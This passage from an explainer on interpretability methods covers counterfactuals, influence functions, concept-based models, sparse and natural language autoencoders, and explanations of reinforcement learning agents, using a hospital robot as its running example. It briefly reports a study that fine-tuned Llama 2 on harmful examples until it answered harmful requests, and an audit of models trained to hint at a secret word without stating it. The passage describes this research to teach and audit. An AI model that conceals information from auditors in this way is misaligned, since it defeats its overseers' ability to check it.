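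The explanations were informative for only some failures. Tan and colleagues also found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% of 300 failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long agent tasks, compared with 41% of 91 failures in mathematics. They therefore could not use the method to explain most of the agent's failures. They tested only models with fewer than 8 billion weights, so the method's usefulness for the largest models is unknown.

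### Combinations and meanings

Samek and Müller name two limits that apply to all these heatmaps. One is that a heatmap shows which inputs were relevant but not whether they mattered separately or only in combination. Neuroscientists, for example, may want to know which brain regions work together, and they can't learn that from a list of important regions.

The formula −1 − 4R + 4B + 4U, which LIME's fit approaches as its width shrinks, has no term that combines the battery and the parcel. If the robot used this formula as its policy, basic LRP would give exactly the same result for today's trip as it does for the actual policy, including the −1 on the constants. Today's heatmap therefore can't distinguish the two policies, even though they sometimes choose different routes.

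The other limit is that a person has to work out what the highlighted pixels in a heatmap mean. This was easy for the copyright tag. If the robot used a camera and the heatmap highlighted a patch of wet paving, the nurse couldn't tell whether the network had responded to rain, a reflection or the colour of the stone. Samek and Müller warn that this interpretation can be difficult and can go wrong. SpRAy reduces the number of heatmaps people have to interpret, but they still have to decide what each cluster represents.

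## Explaining with changed cases and training examples

Attributions describe a decision with numbers. Developers can also explain it with changed versions of the actual case or with examples from the training data.

### Searching for the closest changed case

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that companies should explain automated decisions with counterfactuals. In the paper's example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Such a statement can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing to know how the model works inside. The CJEU later suggested this kind of explanation.

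To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the input. For a case x and a desired score y′, they look for the changed case x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term grows as the score moves further from its target, y′, and d is the distance between the changed case and the actual one. The program solves this repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′.

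For the robot, let d be the number of changed inputs and let the target be −1, a score at which it stays indoors.

| Changed case | Score f | Route | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | courtyard | 16λ |
| Dry weather | 7 | courtyard | 64λ + 1 |
| Battery full | −1 | corridor | 1 |
| Parcel routine | −1 | corridor | 1 |
| Battery full and parcel routine | −3 | corridor | 4λ + 2 |

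The three remaining states are dry, and the robot takes the courtyard in all of them. With λ = 0.05, changing nothing gives the lowest loss, 0.8, so λ has to grow. Once λ is above 1/16, the full battery and the routine parcel tie for the lowest loss.

### Why the rain is missing

Rain has the largest attribution of the three inputs, but the robot's choice didn't turn on it, since dry weather only raises the score.

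Although the input with the largest attribution may appear in no counterfactual, changing an input with no attribution can be enough to change the decision. Suppose it is raining, the battery is low and the parcel is routine, so the robot stays indoors with a score of −1. With the all-zero baseline, the parcel's Shapley value is 0, because the baseline parcel is also routine. Yet an urgent parcel would have sent the robot outside.

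Attributions and counterfactuals answer different questions. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) makes this point about explanation methods in general. A ranking of attributions is therefore not a list of things to change, and a counterfactual does not show that the model ignored everything else.

A semifactual, or "even if", explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, the robot would still have taken the courtyard even if it had not been raining. A related type of explanation gives the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Today that set is the low battery and the urgent parcel.

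### What makes a changed case useful

A counterfactual that changes twenty inputs slightly is hard for people to use. Wachter and colleagues therefore add up the sizes of the changes, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the data. Squaring the changes first would favour many small ones, since two changes of 0.5 would total 0.5 and one change of 1 would total 1. Without squaring, both total 1, and the search tends to change only a few inputs.

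They tested this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, LSAT (entrance exam) score and race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28 and a below-average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the closest case with an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the adjusted distance, the closest was a white student with the same grade average and an LSAT score of 33.5.

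The impossible grade shows why a changed case also has to be realistic. The problem is worst with images, because pixel changes that people can barely see are often enough to change a classifier's output. The changed image is very close to the original but doesn't explain the classifier's decision.

Changes should also be causally consistent. Wachter and colleagues' method holds all other inputs constant, but a borrower who changes jobs to earn more also loses their long record with one employer. Wachter and colleagues reply that one use of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their data, and correcting a wrong entry does not change the others. This is a good defence when someone is contesting a decision, but it is weak when they are planning what to do next.

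A person who wants advice also needs changes they can make. Counterfactuals of this kind are often called recourse. The nurse can charge the battery but can't turn an urgent parcel into a routine one. But if the robot charges from solar panels and its battery is low exactly when it rains, a full battery in the rain is unrealistic. The only realistic counterfactual is then the routine parcel, so no counterfactual is both realistic and something the nurse can bring about.

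Since no single case suits everyone, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. Their search can produce them by starting from different random points.

### How hard the search is

The robot's developers can check all eight states, but a model with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ states. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews research on how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual. A computer can find it efficiently for a linear model or a single decision tree. With a tree, it only has to go through the leaves that give the other decision and count the changes needed to reach each one. For ReLU networks and sums of many trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

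Artelt and colleagues then prove that, if P and NP differ, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation. For models with yes-or-no inputs, no such method can guarantee a value of the quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

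These are worst-case results. The proofs rely on models that encode a hard logic problem, and few credit models are likely to resemble those. Short counterfactuals are also much easier to find. A lender whose model has 87 yes-or-no inputs can try every change of up to three of them in 109,823 runs. If none changes the decision, no counterfactual that short exists.

For longer changes, or for inputs such as income that can take any value, developers mostly rely on searches that can miss the best answer. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonable counterfactual instead of the closest one. This is sensible, but a refused customer then can't be sure there was no easier way to get the loan, whereas a lender with a readable decision tree could prove there wasn't one.

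### Convenient choices and expired advice

The robot's two counterfactuals are equally close under the formula, so the developers have to choose between them. If they counted a change of parcel as 2 and a change of battery as 1, the explanation would always mention the battery. A company can set the distances in the same way to avoid an embarrassing answer, and its choice will look like a technical detail.

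In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues give counterfactuals for five students. Those for the two Black students change their race to white, which reveals that the network's predictions depend on race. Those for the three white students change only the LSAT score, so these students would see no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

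If counterfactuals could include only changes people can make, race would disappear from all five, and the Black students would just see a higher target for their LSAT score. Popoola and Sheppard treat it as unfairness in the explanation itself when some people must change more than others to get a better outcome, even if the model's outcomes pass the usual fairness tests. A system therefore probably needs two separate searches, one for advice, limited to what the person can change, and one for grounds for a complaint, which includes protected characteristics.

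Advice can also stop working when a model is retrained. Suppose the nurse learns that a full battery would have kept the robot indoors and starts charging it before every urgent delivery. The developers then retrain the robot, and the constant in its formula rises from 1 to 2.5. In rain, with a full battery and an urgent parcel, the score is now 2.5 − 4 + 2 = 0.5, so the robot goes out. Similarly, a borrower could spend two years raising their income to £45,000 and still be refused because the lender's model has changed.

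Researchers have responded by looking for changes that work for every model in a set of plausible later versions. The only change that works for both the old and new robots is a full battery and a routine parcel, with scores of −3 and −1.5. More durable advice therefore requires the person to change more. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it retrains its model, and bear the cost itself.

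### Similar cases and prototypes

The nearest cases are the recorded ones most similar to the case being explained. If the robot's log has a rainy trip with an urgent parcel and a full battery, and the robot stayed indoors, that trip works as a counterfactual and is certainly realistic because it happened. A prototype is a typical case that stands for a whole group. For example, a dry trip with a full battery and a routine parcel could represent the robot's ordinary courtyard trips. A few prototypes together give a rough global explanation.

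Examples suit photographs and other data that people recognise at a glance. But a training case can resemble the new case without having had any effect on the model. In a nearest-neighbour model, the similar training cases are the reason for the decision, because the model decides by a vote among them. For most other models, the developers choose how to measure similarity, and the reader has to guess which shared feature mattered.

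### Influence functions

Influence functions measure the effect of a training example instead of its similarity. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developers had left one example out of the training data and trained the model again. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If L is the model's error on a case, then leaving out training example z changes the error on a test case by about

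(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples.

The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the weights would start to move if z were removed from the training data. The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the average training error, and multiplying by its inverse makes the movement smaller in directions where it would quickly raise the error on the other examples. Multiplying by the gradient ∇L(test) converts this movement into a change in the error on the test case. If the result is positive, the error would have been larger without z, so z helped.

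A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the robot predicts the length of a courtyard trip by averaging four recorded trips, which took 4, 5, 6 and 9 minutes, so it predicts 6 minutes. With half the squared error as L, the gradient for the longest trip is 6 − 9 = −3 and H is 1. The formula estimates that leaving this trip out would change the prediction by −3/4, to 5.25 minutes. The actual prediction would be 5 minutes, the average of the other three trips. The gap shrinks as the number of trips grows, because the estimate divides the gradient by n, when the exact change requires dividing by n − 1.

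The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error and that the error curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang found that it still works reasonably well when neither is true. For a small image network that hadn't finished training, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

Koh and Liang's hospital example shows what influence adds to other explanations. They trained a linear model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, after removing most of the children under ten from the data. Of the four children left, three had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about children. Its weights didn't explain these mistakes, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the input for being a child. But for one child the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times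 as influential as any other patient.

Influential training examples needn't look like the case being explained. In another test, one of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish was a picture of a dog.

### Influence in large language models

Nobody can calculate the inverse of H exactly for a model with billions of weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced approximations that work on models with up to 52 billion weights, but later tests raised doubts about the results.

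Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, further trained the chat model Llama 2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. The model then answered most harmful requests. Training on harmless examples alone had almost no such effect, so the harmful ones were responsible. But three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A simpler method, looking for training examples that the model represented in a similar way, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

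The approximations seem more at fault than the idea. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They used this to predict how a model with 2 billion weights would change if they removed a random 1% of the data from its final round of training. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real changes, while older methods did no better than chance. However, accuracy falls as more data are removed, and explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training. That is practical for a short final round but not for the original training of a large model.

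Two tests from autumn 2026 examined the methods that need less computation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact came from one document, but less than 10% when each came from 50. Some decline is expected, because leaving out one of 50 documents changes almost nothing, as with resetting one of two smoke sensors.

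Yu and colleagues also found and fixed a flaw in the usual measure of error. The measure multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the most important word keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing this factor, and scoring each document by its few most relevant words, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Even so, an ordinary keyword search did well throughout, so developers should probably try one first.

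Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that a model learned only when it had those sentences, on average at most 35% of the ten sentences with the highest influence mentioned both halves. Many of the others mentioned only one half and may have helped the model indirectly.

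Removing the sentences also lowered the models' accuracy on such facts by less than 4 percentage points. For much of what a model has learned, then, there may be no short list of responsible training examples to show people.

These uncertainties matter when money depends on the answer, for instance if authors want payment for the use of their books. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Retraining without the disputed data would be better evidence, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence estimates this way, with training data that Sindlinger and colleagues put at 100 million words or fewer.

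## Explaining with human concepts and the network's internal features

Heatmaps and token scores explain a decision in terms of the network's inputs. People looking at a photograph think about rain or stripes rather than pixels, so other methods explain decisions with concepts, which are features that people have words for.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed that heatmaps can fail to convey which concept a network relied on. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs that had a caption at the bottom, sometimes the wrong one. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The participants identified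 the more important one 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues propose testing a concept directly, without retraining the network. Their method is called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors):

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
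2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations (the outputs of the units) in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side.
4. For each image of a class, such as zebras, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If S is positive, a small step towards the concept would raise the score.
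5. Report the share of images for which S is positive.
6. Repeat with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the average share could plausibly be 0.5.

Suppose the hospital robot has a camera instead of a rain sensor, and its developers want to know whether rain makes the network favour the corridor. The layer has two units, and the classifier gives (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for rain. The table compares it with a random direction, (0.8, −0.6), on four trips through the corridor.

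| Trip | Slopes of the corridor score | S for rain | S for the random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share above 0 | | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The random direction also gets a share of 0.75, so the same share for rain is not good evidence on its own. The opposite of that random direction was equally likely to be drawn and would get 0.25. Every random direction has such an opposite, so random directions average 0.5. A real concept's share should stay clearly above or below 0.5 when the developers repeat the test. However, all 500 repetitions use the same concept photographs, so an oddity in those photographs would affect every result. A stricter check would replace the concept photographs with sets of random photographs and count how often those sets do as well.

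In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV confirmed that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Kim and colleagues then tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network's score for grade 1 rose with a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

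### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model lets users correct the concepts it predicts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides the network into two parts. One part, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x. The other, f, predicts the result from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Training requires examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the result.

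For the robot, g could turn the camera picture into the value for rain, and f could be the usual formula. Suppose a sprinkler wets the lens on a dry day, so g outputs "yes" for rain. With a low battery and a routine parcel, the score is −1, so the robot stays indoors. A nurse who sees "rain: yes" on the display can change it to "no", which raises the score to 3 and sends the robot through the courtyard.

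Koh and colleagues built such models without losing much accuracy. One graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Its typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes and was wrong on 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But a program made these corrections by copying the radiologists' labels, so real users would probably do less well.

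*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested 705 people on two tasks. When people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, they were right 73% of the time on their own, 79% when they saw only the model's prediction, and 83% when they could also see and change its six concepts. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong but only 5% of those it got right. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, although people who make corrections may simply be more attentive.

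The other task was to spot fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure" that are partly a matter of judgement. People who could change the concepts did not do significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. Concepts therefore seem most useful when people are unsure of the answer but can easily check each concept.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

Corrections are reliable only if the number for each concept carries no other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it often carries more, a problem known as leakage. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using data that contained no fours or fives. The correct answer was always no, so these concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones.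 Yet a second network that received only the two predictions got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were probabilities that varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network had learned to use this variation.

The robot's value for rain could similarly be 0.95 at night and 0.85 by day, and the part that chooses the route could learn to use the difference. A nurse who changed the value to 1 would then also unknowingly signal that it was night. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode this information in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who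 corrects that value could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

Developers can prevent most leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about the input.

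Preventing leakage also makes a model less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists usually are incomplete, so an accurate model often needs some leakage. On this view, leakage is acceptable if the model still gives the right answer once people have corrected all the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong, because if a model decides only from rounded concepts, those concepts and the rule that combines them explain its decision completely, even if the model is inaccurate.

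*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage. Developers make the concept labels meaningless by shuffling them among the training images, then retrain the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance (10% for ten classes). The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an existing design called LF-CBM leaked strongly.

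### Finding features without naming them first

TCAV and concept bottleneck models need people to choose the concepts, while sparse autoencoders find features without a predefined list. Looking at single units isn't enough to find these features because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, language models are thought to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and each unit takes part in many of them.

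A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions, which it picks from a long list that it also learns. A common version minimises

‖a − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|,

where a is the activation, dᵢ is a direction of length 1, cᵢ is the strength of that feature and λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose a layer has two units and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) from the first two directions, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the third alone, with a penalty of λ. It uses the third, which might turn out to represent rain.

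The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so developers often use a language model to name them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the language model receives texts in which a feature is active to different degrees, with the most relevant words marked, and writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the model uses it to predict how active the feature is in each of 50 texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

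A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the feature affected a particular decision. To find that out, developers have to change the feature and run the network again. Some features have no good description. The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) rejects features that respond to words with unrelated meanings, and it flags vague descriptions such as "important words" as suspect.

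### How accurate the descriptions are

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes a whole activation in words. One language model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the developers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and that the descriptions become more informative during training.

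But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Suppose the describing model always wrote "snow" when the robot's camera showed rain. The other model would learn that "snow" stands for rain and could rebuild the activation perfectly, but the description would mislead a nurse.

Tests support this worry. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims in descriptions of a language model's activations and measured how this affected the reconstruction. Descriptions could pass the reconstruction test by getting the gist right, even if their claims were not faithful. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also warns that existing methods can produce incomplete or invented descriptions. Its own method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the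 gist of a text from the model's activations than the best earlier method, but at most 9.3 points more of the details. Even a perfect score on this test would show only what the model had read, not why it made a decision.

Another objection is that the describing model might just guess the nearby text and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, so an auditor would probably miss it in a single description but find it by reading many. The describing model can't have copied the word from the models' answers, but it may have guessed it from the hints. For now, developers should treat each claim in a description as a lead to test, not as an explanation to give a user.

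### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A network may also use concepts that people don't have. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another strong chess network represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

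In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their study directly tests Samek and Müller's hope that explanations can yield new knowledge.

They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. For each concept, the researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

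v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation along the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ₜ is the activation along a worse line. A concept is therefore something the chosen line has more of at every step. For concepts the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed.

They then removed concepts that were not teachable or not new. To test teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they kept a concept only if v was easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 1.8% of the concepts passed both tests.

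The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
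|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But an average of 0.85 with this split of gains, ties and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the gain is less certain than they report.

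The study also had no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have started looking for strange moves in general after seeing AlphaZero's surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, the concept's positions worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with grandmasters would have made the result much stronger.

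One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. That pawn move weakened Black's king, and without it White's later queen sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

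In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near its own king. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. The grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

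## Explaining an agent that acts over many steps

The reason for an agent's action often lies in what happens afterwards, and a list of attributions for the present situation doesn't show that. For example, AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 made sense only because of a queen sacrifice several moves later.

There is also no labelled right answer to compare the action with, since an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, not from labelled examples as an image classifier does. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the usual categories of explanation methods therefore fit agents poorly.

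### Rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action. The number is positive for results they want and negative for results they don't. By trial and error, the agent learns a policy that collects a high total. The Q-value, which VIPER also uses, is the total reward to expect after an action:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

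Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards for taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. E means the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an r₂ of 10 adds only 8.1 to the sum.

A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′. Rewards at the end of a task gradually change the estimates for the actions that led to them.

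Suppose the hospital robot learned its policy in this way, and today's Q-values are 1 for the courtyard and −2 for the corridor, which gives the same difference of 3 as before. "It went out because 1 is more than −2" is faithful but doesn't help the nurse. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with the example of a robot that received penalties near some stairs. After training, routes near the stairs have lower Q-values, but nothing in the policy shows that the stairs were the reason.

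### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted occlusion to agents that play video games from the screen image. They blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the policy changes:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the blurred patch, and π lists the policy's raw outputs, one for each action. Repeating this calculation across the screen gives a heatmap for every frame. The method blurs the patch instead of covering it with a grey square because a square can add edges and colours that the agent might mistake for objects.

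Their agent for Pong won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. The researchers first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. But while it prepared the shot, the heatmap highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a series of movements that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. This is plausible, but a game against a different opponent would have been a better test.

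In a more controlled experiment, they added pixels to the screen that revealed a strong agent's most likely move. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels. Both kinds of agent played similarly, but the heatmaps showed which ones relied on the hints. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind, 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the other. After the students saw the heatmaps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% chose the other. As in LIME's husky experiment, the same students answered both times.

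The squared formula doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against an action. The rain, the low battery and the urgent parcel would each get ½ · 4² = 8 if the hospital robot's raw outputs were f for the courtyard and 0 for the corridor.

### Keeping only what matters to the chosen action

These heatmaps also highlight things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would only make a different bishop move more attractive.

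Their method, SARFA, tests for both problems. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′).

Δp is how far the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed. It stays small if all actions get worse together, as with the queen. SARFA then calculates the shares among the other actions only and measures how much they change, using a standard measure called the KL divergence, D. It converts this into K = 1/(1 + D), which is small if the feature mainly affects other actions, as with the pawn. The final score is

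S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either K or Δp is low.

The robot has only one other action, so K is always 1. The courtyard's share is 0.95 today and would be 0.27 with a full battery, so Δp for the battery is 0.68 and its score is 0.81. The parcel also scores 0.81. Without the rain, the courtyard's share would rise, so Δp is negative and SARFA leaves the rain out, as Grad-CAM does.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players. The players solved 57% without a heatmap, 72% with SARFA's heatmaps and 41% with those of Greydanus and colleagues. With a third method they solved only 25%, although Puri and colleagues describe its heatmaps in the paper's text as marginally better than none. A poor heatmap can evidently be worse than no heatmap. But the study measured how well the heatmaps helped players find the best move, not how accurately they showed why Stockfish chose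 it.

### Splitting the reward by kind

Sometimes the explanation for an agent's behavior lies in its reward function rather than on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Ms. Pac-Man agent that failed to avoid the ghosts, and heatmaps showed that it wasn't tracking them. The researchers then found that the reward function gave no penalty when a ghost caught the agent.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain actions through the rewards directly. They divide the reward into kinds that people understand and learn a separate Q-value for each kind. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value. For the robot, they could look like this:

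| Kind of reward | Courtyard | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Energy | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| Falls | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The last column is already an explanation, but a long one if there are many kinds of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here the only one is the risk of falling, so the sum is 5.
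2. Take the advantages in order of size, starting with the largest, until they add up to more than this sum. Punctuality alone gives 6, so the search stops.
3. To show that all these advantages were needed, leave out the smallest and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Without punctuality nothing is left, so the risk of falling is enough.

The nurse could then read: "It went outside because the parcel will arrive sooner, and that outweighs the risk of a fall." If the risk of falling counted for 7 instead of 5, the earlier arrival alone wouldn't outweigh it, and the explanation would also have to mention the energy saved.

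This answers the nurse's question better than a list of inputs would. The nurse already knows that it is raining and the parcel is urgent, and wants to know what the robot gains by going out in the rain. The table also shows that the courtyard route uses less energy, which partly explains why a low battery would send the robot outside. It doesn't explain why a fall is penalized as heavily as it is.

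The short explanation could still mislead the nurse about the battery. Punctuality alone outweighs the risk of falling, yet the robot would have stayed indoors with a full battery. This can happen if a low battery makes the robot drive slowly down the long corridor, because the battery then affects punctuality as well as energy. With a full battery, the differences in punctuality, energy and risk of falling might be 4, 0 and −5, which add up to −1, so the robot would stay indoors. Naming the kind of reward that decided the choice doesn't show which inputs affected it, so developers should probably show a counterfactual next to the shortest reason.

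### Learning the separate values correctly

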